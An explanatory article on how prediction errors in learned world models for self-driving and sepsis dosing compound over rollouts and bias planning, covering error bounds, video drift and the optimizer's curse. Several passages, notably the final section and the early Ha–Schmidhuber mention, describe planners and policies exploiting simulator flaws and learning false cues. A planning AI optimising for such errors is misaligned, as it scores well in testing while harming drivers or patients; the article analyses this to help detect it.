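# How errors in learned simulators reach planning decisions in driving and medicine

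## What a learned simulator is and how planners use it

A learned simulator is a computer model, trained on recorded data, that predicts what will happen next if a system takes a given action. Much of the research literature calls it a world model. Its main use is in planning. A planner is the part of a system that chooses actions, such as the program that steers a self-driving car or recommends a drug dose. The planner can try out actions in the simulator before taking one, or learn its behaviour there, and developers can test it there before using it on real roads or patients. All three uses are attractive because a bad decision inside a simulator hurts nobody. But the simulator's predictions can be wrong, and those errors can carry over into the real manoeuvre or dose.

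### A merge and a dose

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. Two examples illustrate it. In the first, the planner of a car on a slip road must decide several times a second whether to pull into a gap in the traffic or wait. In the second, a clinician treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must set the doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) allows 25 combinations of the two treatments at each interval. An influential system that Komorowski and colleagues published the same year described each patient by 48 features, according to *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024).

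The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the car, that includes where the other vehicles are, how wet the road is and whether the driver behind is paying attention. The planner never sees the full state, only an *observation* of it, such as a set of camera images or a patient's chart. An *action* is whatever the planner controls. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), which describes driving software trained at the company comma.ai, defines an action as a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration. A *transition* is the step to the next state after the action. For example, the car starts to merge, and the van behind brakes or doesn't. The *reward* is a numerical score for the outcome, high for a smooth merge or a patient who survives, and the planner aims for the largest total over the whole episode. A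 *policy* is a fixed rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because a single observation leaves out so much, policies often take the whole history so far as input.

A learned simulator stands in for the transition. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which builds one for sepsis, defines it as a mapping

(s, a) → p(s′, o | s, a)

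Given the patient's current state s and a candidate treatment a, the model returns probabilities for the next state s′ and for clinical outcomes o. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form, in which the model takes the history and a series of H actions and predicts the next H states and rewards. H is the *horizon*. The paper also notes that the state can consist of pixels, a map of occupied space, numbers that have no meaning outside the model, or expected rewards alone. A simulator can therefore be quite good for choosing actions without producing anything a person could look at and check.

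A model that predicts one step at a time makes a longer forecast by taking its own output as input, and the resulting sequence is called a *rollout*. *EHRWorld* (2026), for example, simulates patient histories. It starts from a patient's background and a time stamp, and at each step it receives a set of clinical actions. For an inquiry, such as a blood test, the model samples a result. For an intervention, such as a drug, it returns nothing and logs the event. Both go into the patient's history, which the model uses for the next step. The effect of a simulated drug can therefore only appear in later simulated test results, and once the model has produced one result, every later prediction depends partly on it. Two days of dosing at four-hour intervals takes 12 steps, and a five-second merge takes 25 at the five frames per second that Goff and colleagues use.

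### From Dyna to Dreamer

The idea goes back to Dyna, a 1990 design that learns a policy and a model of its environment at the same time. Sutton tested it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The program learned in the same way from real and simulated moves. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, it had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Sutton also tested what happened when he closed the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. One version of Dyna earned almost no reward from then on, while two others took about 800 steps to find the new route.

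Later systems replaced the table of maze squares with neural networks. Some predicted the pixels a robot's camera would see next. Others predicted a *latent state*, a compact set of numbers that the network computes from its observations. One of these was David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 World Models system, whose agent learned to exploit flaws in its simulator. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, which learns its policy from rollouts in latent space. In medicine, Raghu (2018) applied a similar approach to intensive-care records in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, and reported an improvement from blending the learned strategy with clinicians' existing practice. Waymo (2026) uses such a model to generate rare road events for its robotaxi software, and *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists systems for simulating disease progression, treatment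 response, ultrasound guidance and surgery.

### Hand-built, reconstructed and generated worlds

Engineers used simulators long before anyone trained one from data. In SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA, three popular traffic and driving simulators, the other vehicles typically follow simple rules or replay recorded tracks, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. One such rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, governs how a car follows the one in front, and another, MOBIL, governs lane changes. These rules capture important features of traffic as a whole but represent the variety of individual drivers poorly. This is a problem when simulating a merge, because the outcome depends on what one particular vehicle does. The medical counterpart would be a set of equations for how a drug spreads through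 the body and leaves it.

A learned simulator takes its behaviour from logs instead of hand-written rules. This lets it capture variety that the rules miss, but when it is wrong, an engineer can't look for a faulty rule as they could in a hand-built simulator. Its quality depends on its *training envelope*, the range of situations and actions that the logs cover. For driving, the envelope includes little hazardous driving because, as *ReSim* (2025) notes, collecting varied examples of it on real roads isn't feasible.

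Simulators that start from recordings also differ in how much of a scene they have to invent. A reconstruction takes a recorded drive and renders it again from nearby positions. Goff and colleagues use a simple version that estimates the distance to each point in a camera image, calculates where those points would appear from a new position, and fills in whatever the camera could not see. This works only close to the recorded path, typically within 4 metres, and it does badly at night because it does not model how light behaves. It also assumes that everything else in the scene behaves as recorded, so a neighbouring car does not react if the simulated car swerves towards it.

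A generative simulator creates driving scenes or patient histories, including ones that were never recorded. It can follow a car down a road the original car never took, which Waymo presents as an advantage over reconstructions that break down visually far from the recorded route. But errors in a generated scene can be harder to detect. A generated merge can look flawless even if a van in it brakes as no real driver would, and there is no recording to compare it with, as there is for a reconstruction.

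### How an error gets out

Wang and colleagues list several uses for such models. The three that matter most for safety are planning inside the model in real time, training a policy inside it, and testing a finished planner inside it. A prediction error reaches the outside world differently in each.

In live planning, the planner runs candidate actions through the simulator and takes the one with the best predicted result. The sepsis system in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* works this way, comparing candidate treatments before it prescribes one. Suppose the car's simulator wrongly predicts that the van will brake for a merging car. "Merge now" then scores better than "wait", and the car pulls out because of the error. Many errors don't change the decision. If the simulator is too optimistic about every option by the same amount, the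 ranking stays the same and the planner chooses as it would with a perfect model. Live planning also allows for correction, because the next real observation replaces the predicted one and the planner can choose again. The car can do this within a fraction of a second, but the sepsis system has to wait four hours, and by then the drug is already in the patient's bloodstream.

When a simulator is used to train a policy, its errors affect decisions through what the policy learns. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes this kind of training for Dreamer 4, a system that plays the video game Minecraft. The simulator first learns from recorded play. The system then learns to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards. After that, it generates rollouts from recorded starting points and strengthens the actions that turned out better than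 expected, with a penalty for straying far from the imitated behaviour. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training. However, a policy that has learned something false does little harm in Minecraft. The events and rewards in the rollouts are the model's predictions, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that errors in them can accumulate and bias the resulting decisions.

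Both of Goff and colleagues' driving simulators had errors that could affect the policies trained in them. In the reconstructions, visual flaws grew with the car's distance from the recorded path, and the policy learned to use them as a cue for what to do next, although the cue doesn't exist on real roads. To counter this, they limited the image-processing part to passing on roughly 700 bits of information. The error in their learned simulator was harder to notice. When they commanded a sideways drift of half a metre, the car in the generated video drifted by less than that. A policy trained on such video learns to treat its steering errors as smaller than they are. The trained policy runs without the simulator, but it keeps what it learned there in every car that uses the software. It can still use real observations to locate the car, but they don't change the rule by which it acts.

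Testing doesn't change the planner, but an error in the simulator can change the *verdict* (the pass, fail or score) and so what people decide to release. Such an error can waste engineering time by failing a safe planner, or put an unsafe one on the road by passing it. *RECAST* (2026) shows how easily a verdict can change. It ran one planner through scenes built from Waymo recordings, in which another vehicle cut in, came from the opposite direction or stood still facing the car. The outcomes varied even though only the method of drawing that other vehicle changed. A flaw in the image can change the plan; the car then follows the first five points of the changed plan, ends up somewhere else and gets its next image from there. The renderer may therefore be the cause of a crash at the end of such a sequence. *RECAST* proposes a better renderer, so its case is stronger if existing renderers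 cause errors, but with the planner and the scripted motions held fixed, it is hard to see what else could explain the difference.

One simulator may well serve two of these uses, training and testing. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes Waymo's generated worlds as a place to train on rare cases, and Waymo's own post also calls them a safety benchmark. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator can learn a false pattern from the simulator's errors and then score well for relying on it, because the test contains the same errors.

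### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

*DriveE2E* (2025) sorts driving tests by what controls the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In an *open-loop* test, both come from a recording. The tester shows the planner camera images from a merge that a human drove, and measures how far the planned path lies from the human's. The next image is always the one the human's car recorded, whatever the planner proposes. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner's actions affect what happens next. If the planner pulls out early, the next image shows the view from the new lane, with a van close behind. For sepsis, an open-loop test would compare the recommended doses with those that clinicians gave. A closed-loop test would give the recommended doses to a simulated patient, whose blood pressure would change in response.

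The two kinds of test can rank planners in opposite orders. Goff and colleagues trained one policy only by imitating recordings and two others inside simulators, then ran both kinds of test on all three.

| Where the policy trained | Lane-centring tests passed (closed-loop) | Lane-change tests passed (closed-loop) | Average path error on recordings (open-loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
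| In the reconstruction | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| In the learned simulator | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recordings failed most of the tests in which its own steering affected what happened next. These tests covered only steering, in a conventional driving simulator, so we can learn little from them about merging in traffic. The two simulator-trained policies were later used in real cars. Over about two months, a group of 500 users had them switched on for roughly half the distance driven. This shows that drivers found the policies useful, but it is weaker evidence of how safe they were.

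*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for such disagreements. An open-loop test scores the planner only in situations that a good human driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations its own driving creates. Open-loop scores also often penalise a sensible action just because the human did something else. They can also be too high. According to *LaWanle* (2026), a planner gains credit on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, just for extrapolating the car's current motion. The survey also cautions that closed-loop scores depend on details of the simulator that no real drive contains.

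Some tests are only partly interactive. *DriveE2E* renders new views for the car under test, so the car sees the results of its own steering, but other road users follow their recorded tracks and never react to it. The second version of NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but as *LaWanle* points out, the planner still never sees a view that its own plan produced.

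*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway roadworks, gives a small example of what closed-loop testing adds to replay. Its two planners came within 0.02 of each other on the overall closed-loop score, but one drove more aggressively and covered more of the route, while the other committed fewer infractions. Replay could not have distinguished them, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. *WorkIng* could run closed-loop tests only in the CARLA simulator, because its real highway footage cannot react to what a planner does. Running the same test on the real scenes would require simulating those reactions, and any errors in the simulation would affect the score.

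## How small prediction errors grow over a plan

A learned simulator can be accurate one step ahead and badly wrong thirty steps ahead, because after the first step it predicts from its own predictions. Researchers call this compounding error. How fast the error grows depends on how much the simulator adds at each step and on whether the system being simulated magnifies or shrinks existing errors.

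### The error recursion

Suppose the simulator in the car on the slip road predicts the position of the van behind. If the simulator and the world start from the same state and receive the same actions, E(t) is the distance between the predicted and real states after t steps. Two numbers limit how E(t) grows. The one-step error, d, is the most by which the simulator can miss the next state when it starts from a real one. The sensitivity, L, is the largest factor by which one step of the simulator can multiply the distance between two states.

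After the first step the simulator starts from a slightly wrong state, which contributes at most L × E(t) to the next error. Even from the right state it could have missed by d. So

E(t+1) ≤ L × E(t) + d

Since E(0) is zero, the limit is d after one step, d + Ld after two and d + Ld + L²d after three. Adding up the series for T steps gives

E(T) ≤ d × (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply T × d if L is exactly 1. Here is the limit for a one-step error of 5 centimetres. At five predictions a second, 30 steps cover six seconds.

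| Sensitivity L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.31 m | 0.80 m | 8.2 m |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.50 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.9 | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 0.48 m |

All three simulators would score the same on a test of one-step accuracy, and they are still hard to tell apart after one second. After six seconds, one may place the van 8 metres from its true position, while the simulator with L at 0.9 is still within half a metre. Its error never exceeds that, however long the rollout.

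*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the same limit for simulators that predict probabilities. It also shows that L can be the sensitivity of the simulator or of the real system, whichever is smaller, and that the error can reach the limit in simple linear systems. If L is the real system's sensitivity, the one-step error has to stay below d at the simulated states as well as the real ones. But a long rollout may go outside the training envelope, where the simulator's one-step error could be far more than 5 centimetres.

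Whether a small error shrinks or grows depends on how the real system responds to small changes. Drivers who follow another car tend to restore their usual gap, so if a simulator places the van half a metre too far back, the simulated driver speeds up a little and the error shrinks. Many drugs leave the blood faster when their concentration is higher, so an error in the estimated concentration shrinks between doses. In a merge, the error can grow. A van driver who sees the car half a metre further forward may brake and let it in, while one who sees it half a metre further back may accelerate and close the gap, and within three seconds the two situations are very different. The same simulator can therefore be reliable for minutes on an empty motorway but for only a second or two in a merge. In medicine, a small error about a patient's blood pressure matters much more near the point where the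 heart begins to fail for lack of oxygen.

### The simulation lemma

Errors in a car's predicted position can be measured in metres, but many outcomes are yes-or-no events, such as whether the van brakes. For these, the simulation lemma limits how far a simulator's estimate of a plan's value can be from the true value. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma.

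The lemma measures one-step error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the simulator's probability for an event and the true probability. If the van brakes 70% of the time and the simulator predicts 71%, the error e is 0.01. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by g^t, where g is the discount factor. With g at 0.99, a plan's total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − g) = 100.

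Now let D be the largest gap between a plan's value in the simulator and its real value, assuming that the simulator gets the rewards themselves right. After one step, the gap has two sources. Where the simulator and the world agree on the next state, they can still disagree about everything after it, by at most D. Where they disagree, the simulator has moved a share e of the probability to the wrong futures, and in the worst case it has swapped a future worth 1/(1 − g) for one worth nothing. Both come one step later, so the discount applies to each:

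D ≤ g × D + g × e/(1 − g)

Solving for D gives

D ≤ g × e/(1 − g)²

With a per-step error e of 0.01 and a discount factor g of 0.99, the bound on the error in a plan's value is 99, and the value itself can be at most 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the value of a long plan, even when the simulator is 99% right at every step.

Part of this comes from a loose proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total soon exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated futures. At least a share (1 − e) of the overlap remains after each step, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t. For the same figures, this limits the error to about 49.7, and they construct an example that reaches this limit.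 In the example, the simulated system receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the real system also has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state with no reward and no exit. Because the simulator leaves out that state, it predicts a return of 100 for a plan that actually yields about 50.

A planner that chooses between plans can lose twice the value error, because it can both underrate the best plan and overrate a worse one. Suppose the error is at most 10. Waiting has a true value of 60 and a simulated value of 50, while merging now has a true value of 41 and a simulated value of 51. The planner merges and loses 19. It could never lose more than 20, because it picks the plan with the highest simulated value, and each simulated value is within 10 of the true one. Twice Lobel and Parr's 49.7 is 99.4, so even the best possible version of the lemma allows the chosen plan to lose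 nearly everything.

Errors accumulate less over short plans. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers plans with a fixed number of steps in which only the final outcome is scored, from 0 to 1, and shows that the total-variation error after H steps is at most H × e, where e is the error per step. Two days of sepsis treatment take 12 steps, so a 1% error per step could shift a predicted chance of survival by up to 12 percentage points. The planner could then choose a treatment whose true chance of survival is up to 24 points below that of the best one. It is certain to find the best treatment if that treatment beats every alternative by more than 24 points, but few choices in intensive care have so large a gap.

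Suppose the simulated and real sequences have a 0.1% chance of diverging permanently at each step. The chance that they diverge within 100 steps, or 20 seconds of driving, is 1 − 0.999^100, about 9.5%. Most of these divergences would be harmless. For example, the simulated van may brake when the real one doesn't, at a moment when the car has plenty of room either way. But a crash rate anywhere near one in ten for every 20 seconds of driving would be intolerable. Reducing the chance of divergence over 100 steps to one in a million would require a per-step chance of about one in 100 million.

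### How far the bounds exaggerate

These results are all worst-case bounds, and the real error may be far smaller. L has to cover the most sensitive situation in the system, even if a rollout never goes near it. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a robot moving on a grid. If the robot tries to move up and a wall blocks it, it stays put, while from the neighbouring square it would succeed. The distance between the two positions doubles in one move, so L is 2 for the whole grid. With an L of 2, the upper bound on a 5-centimetre error grows to more than 50,000 kilometres over 30 steps.

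In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) show that such a limit can be a poor predictor of actual error. They simulated 50-node networks in seven shapes and trained six kinds of model to predict how the nodes change. For the network in which every node connects to every other, they estimated an amplification of about 225 per step, by far the highest. Yet it had the lowest typical error of the seven after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. All three runs diverged on a network with a few heavily connected hubs, where the estimate was only 24.

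Five of the six models that Song and Cai tested were more accurate after 48 steps than after one, although the paper concludes that error rises with the horizon. The simplest model's typical squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.0003, but the errors of all five crept up again after the first 8 to 16 steps. The sixth model's error rose from an already high 0.58 to 0.99. The other five models' errors probably fell because the simulated networks damp disturbances. When Song and Cai disturbed the nodes in networks with fixed connections, the effect quickly died away. When the connections could also change, models trained only on fixed connections had about 11 times the error of models trained on changing ones. These results are evidence that damping can outweigh compounding, but the networks were artificial, so we can infer little from them about how often this happens in traffic or in patients.

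Errors can also cancel. If each step's error is as likely to push the van forwards as backwards, and L is 1, the typical error after 30 steps is 0.05 × √30, or about 0.27 metres, instead of 1.5 metres. The errors cancel this way only if they are random. Goff and colleagues' simulator made the car drift less than commanded, an error that always points the same way. *LongForcing* (2026) reports that in long generated videos, the model's internal numbers shifted in a consistent direction as the rollout went on. Even when the errors are random, a planner that searches through many plans tends to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is.

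*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes value error as growing quadratically with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g). *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the growth linear and argues that no method that learns from single steps can generally do better. These descriptions are compatible because doubling the horizon quadruples the limit on the error but also doubles the total reward available, so the error as a share of that reward only doubles. The *Note* objects to the lemma because it requires the one-step error to be small in total variation, which is hard to estimate or to train for directly. It argues that this problem with the one-step error is mistakenly blamed on compounding.

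Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the real system moves an object by one distance and the simulator moves it by a slightly different one. The predicted and actual positions never coincide, so the total-variation error can be 1, the maximum, even if they are a millimetre apart. By this measure, a simulator that places the van 5 centimetres off is as bad as one that places it hundreds of kilometres off, and the lemma provides no guarantee for either. Measuring error by distance avoids the problem, but the limit on value error that Asadi and colleagues derive from distances requires rewards that change gradually with the state. The reward for driving changes abruptly at the point of contact, where a few centimetres separate a near miss from a collision.

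So the bounds can't be used to predict how wrong a given simulator will be, but they show that one-step accuracy alone is not enough to justify trusting a long plan. The experiments with artificial networks don't weaken that conclusion, because those rollouts also needed damping to be safe.

### Replanning and actions that cannot be undone

Planners that run live can plan again after each real observation, which protects them better than favourable averages do. The policy in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a sequence of actions but executes only the first, so it can still respond to what happens. A car that replans five times a second never accumulates the 8-metre error six seconds ahead, because each new observation resets the error to roughly zero and the car can adjust its plan thirty times in those six seconds.

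The forecast still has to be good enough to choose the first action, and replanning can correct a bad choice only while a good alternative remains. If the car starts to drift towards the gap and the van doesn't slow down, the car can drift back. Once the car is alongside the van with a barrier on the other side, it may have no good options left, even if it observes the van accurately. If a simulator wrongly predicts that the lane ahead will clear, and a car travelling at 25 metres a second brakes one second too late as a result, it loses 25 metres of stopping distance that replanning can't recover. In sepsis treatment, a clinician can't simply remove a litre of fluid that turned out to be too much.

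Irreversible actions also weaken the other replies. Opposite errors can still cancel within a single forecast but not across journeys, because a merge that goes better than predicted doesn't make up for one that ends in a crash. The worst case is also less remote, since Lobel and Parr's example reaches its limit because the system enters a state it can't leave, and death and serious injury are such states. The point about damping still holds. If the system pulls a forecast back towards the truth before the planner has to commit, the first action will probably be sound. A developer would have to show this for irreversible actions in particular, since good average accuracy may come mostly from situations in which any error is easy to correct.

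Replanning does not stop errors from accumulating when a planner is trained or tested in a simulator, because the observations that would reset the error also come from the simulator. In a simulated one-minute drive, the planner replans 300 times, each time from a simulated state that may have drifted further from anything that would occur on a real road.

### Shorter rollouts

The obvious remedy is to stop a rollout before the error grows large. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, made this a standard technique for training policies. Their method starts from a recorded real state, runs the model for a few steps under the current policy, adds the result to the training data, and repeats from another real state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives the quadratic growth of value error as the reason such methods keep rollouts to fewer than about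 10 steps. In the van example, stopping after 5 steps cuts the limit on the error from 8.2 metres to 0.31 metres for a system that amplifies errors.

Janner and colleagues reported that this method learned from less data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best methods that use no model. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed completely. Their theory had not predicted these results, because it was so pessimistic that it always favoured real data over simulated data until they added a measurement of how well the model did on states it hadn't trained on. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to where the model seems reliable.

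Short rollouts have two drawbacks for safety. They start from recorded states, and driving logs contain few near-collisions. They also leave out everything that happens after they end. To evaluate a five-step rollout of a merge, the planner needs an estimate of how the five seconds after it will go. This estimate usually comes from a second learned model that predicts total future reward, and it can also be wrong. If a drug's harm appears after two days, nearly all of the outcome comes after a short rollout ends.

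Another remedy keeps the long horizon but stops feeding the model's predictions back into it. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses models that predict the state several steps ahead directly from the present state and a list of actions. The limit on the value error then adds up the errors of these direct predictions, without multiplying them by L at each step. Song and colleagues apply the idea to robots, with a model that predicts a whole sequence of future states at once. On 19 simulated tasks with a humanoid robot, it did better on average than the methods they compared it with. They then tested it on a real four-legged robot, which learned to walk on two legs. However, predicting six seconds ahead in a single step is harder than predicting a fifth of a second ahead, so d may be larger. The actions also have to be fixed in advance, while in a closed-loop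 test each action depends on what the planner has just seen.

### Drift in video simulators

Many recent simulators generate video one frame or short block of frames at a time, basing each on the video they have already produced. Errors in earlier frames can therefore carry into later ones, and researchers call the resulting decline in quality *drift*. According to *ABot-World-0* (2026), drift can appear as blurred images, objects that change identity, movement that slows down, or a picture that freezes. The paper also notes that drift persists even in models trained on their own generated video, because they can't attend to all of a long history at once.

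The most detailed measurements come from Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*. They gave 12 interactive video models a starting image and a series of keyboard commands, such as "forward" or "look left", and scored rollouts of up to a minute. The action score compares the camera's movement with the commands. The memory score compares the scene before and after the commands move the camera away and back. These are the average scores out of 100 for first-person views.

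| | Up to 15 s | 15–30 s | 30–60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following actions | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Visual quality | 71.9 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Memory of the scene | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Overall | 63.2 | 59.8 | 54.0 |

The models' videos continued to follow commands long after the scenes had begun to lose consistency. In a driving test, the car would steer correctly past a parked lorry, but the lorry would be gone when the camera turned back. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in visual quality is an artefact, because their score compares the best and worst three seconds of each video and a longer video has more chances to contain a bad stretch. The overall score also includes a physics score that they measured only on 60-second rollouts and reused for every length.

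Individual models differed widely from the averages. HY-World 1.5 matched at least part of the command in 97.9% of frames in 15-second rollouts but only 74.7% in 60-second ones, while LingBot-World 2.0 went from 98.1% to 94.1%. Genie 3, the Google DeepMind model behind Waymo's generated worlds, had the best memory score at every length, but that score still dropped from 80 to 62. Memory scores on short rollouts barely predicted how much a model would later decline, with a correlation of only 0.06.

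Drift does not always build up steadily. The picture quality of one model, SANA-WM-AR, was nearly the same in the last three seconds as in the first, but on average its worst three seconds scored 17% below its best. Comparing only the start and the end would have missed this drop, and a planner under test would have driven through it.

Some rollouts are much more stable. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compared 12 versions of the component that compresses video frames into a latent state. It ran each for 64 seconds, or 1,280 frames, on 256 clips of robots handling objects. None collapsed, and the robot's actions were almost as easy to recover from the video at the end as at the start. But the statistical distance between generated and real video grew, by between 0.8 and 2.7 points a second for 11 of the 12 versions and by 14.5 points a second for the twelfth,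 Wan 2.2. Wan 2.2 began with the best images and would have ranked first in a five-second test, but within about nine seconds its images matched the real ones less closely than those of an entire family of versions that had started behind it.

*LongForcing* explains why short tests are unreliable. If drift first appears after 20 seconds, no test or training signal that stops at 10 can detect it. Yet many models train on short clips. *Rolling Sink* (2026) took a base model trained on five-second clips and extended its rollouts to five minutes. With the existing methods it compared, quality degraded or fluctuated as frames accumulated. Its own method of managing the model's memory of earlier frames kept quality higher and steadier.

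Corrections can help without retraining on real video. In 50-second rollouts from 128 written prompts, *Clean Forcing* (2026) found that picture quality fell throughout in the original model but levelled off after 10 seconds in the corrected version. The correction also reduced drift by 48% and 60% in two interactive world models. One of these models had shown no drift when the camera stood still, which suggests that tests need realistic movement to reveal the problem. In the other, the correction also reduced motion by 17%. That may be acceptable in a film, but in a traffic simulator, slower or fewer moving vehicles would make the test easier.

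Almost all of these scores measure how the video looks or whether the camera moves as instructed. None measures the error in the van's position, which the recursion describes and which determines whether a merge is safe. Most also come from general-purpose and robot models, so the horizons of driving models such as Vista and Epona still need to be measured. For traffic, Rahmani and colleagues list the stability of long rollouts among the requirements that earlier surveys of simulation did not address. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that researchers still have no standard way to measure drift, and it found no analysis in the work it covered that puts an upper limit on how fast drift can grow. Without such a limit, a developer can only measure how long a simulator's rollouts stay close to reality in each kind of situation where the planner will rely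 on them.

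## Why planners seek out a simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate for most plans can still be badly wrong about the one a planner chooses. A plan can score well because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. A planner that just picks the highest-scoring plan therefore tends to choose plans that look good only because the simulator is wrong about them, which researchers call model exploitation.

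Compounding error grows along a rollout whatever the plan, while model exploitation comes from comparing plans and can happen in a single step. Suppose the car's simulator correctly predicts the outcome of 999 out of 1,000 possible merges, but for the remaining one it wrongly predicts that the van will brake. If the planner picked a merge at random, the prediction would be right 99.9% of the time. But if the wrong prediction gives that merge the best score, the planner chooses it every time.

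*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy A has a higher value than another policy B in the simulator but a lower value in reality. The paper proves that when a policy can vary continuously, for example in how often it chooses each action, a simulator that doesn't give every policy the same value either ranks all policies exactly as the real system does or reverses at least one pair. This is also true among nearly optimal policies. The proof covers systems with a finite number of states and actions, and the reversals it guarantees may be trivially small.

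The paper therefore also asks when a simulator is safe from large reversals, in which the simulator prefers A by more than some amount k and reality prefers B by more than k. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total-variation error of e per step, no such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), is at most

H = [1 + k + √((1 − k)² + 4k/e)] / 2

If the error is 1% per step and k is 1, the largest reward possible in one step, then H is 11 steps. That is about two seconds for the car and 44 hours for the sepsis patient. An effective horizon of 100 steps would require an error of about 0.01% per step.

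### The optimizer's curse

Even a simulator with no systematic bias will usually overrate the plan it scores highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis in general. Suppose a simulator scores n equally good merges, and its scores are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size. The best score is below a value v only if all n scores are, which has probability F(v)^n, where F(v) is the probability that a single score is below v. The average best score can be calculated from this formula.

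| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler's table stops at 10 plans. The last two rows here come from the formula that *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives. If the standard deviation is 5 points on a scale of 100, the best of 1,000 merges looks about 16 points better than it is.

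The result holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed and the plans aren't equally good. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. So the winner is overrated by at least as much as the best plan is. If the scores are right on average, the best plan's average overrating is zero, so the winner's is at least zero.

When the plans are equally good, the curse only makes the planner overrate its choice, but when they differ in value, the planner can also choose the wrong one. For three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the second figure from the 0.22 given in the original article. The effect is smaller when the plans share most of their errors, because a shared error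 leaves the ranking unchanged.

### How more search can make the outcome worse

Despite the curse, searching more plans tends to find better ones if all the scores have normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and the plan with the highest score is still the best bet. A longer search can become harmful when some bad plans have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose the simulator scores ordinary merges correctly, and their values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. But one merge in 1,000 falls in a region where the simulator gives a score of 100 to a merge whose true value is 0.

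| Merges searched | Chance that the search includes a faulty one | Average predicted value of the choice | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 66 | 65 |
| 100 | 10% | 77 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 94 | 30 |

Increasing the number of merges from 10 to 100 raises the real value slightly, but increasing it to 1,000 then cuts the real value by more than half, while the predicted value keeps rising.

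Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published learned simulators. One task, called Wall, requires moving through a door into another room. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the simulator predicts will end nearest the goal, and draws the next 300 from around those. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds, the usual number, and to 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling through round 30.

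In the same study, after 10 rounds, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans showed up in their real results. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the simulator's errors.

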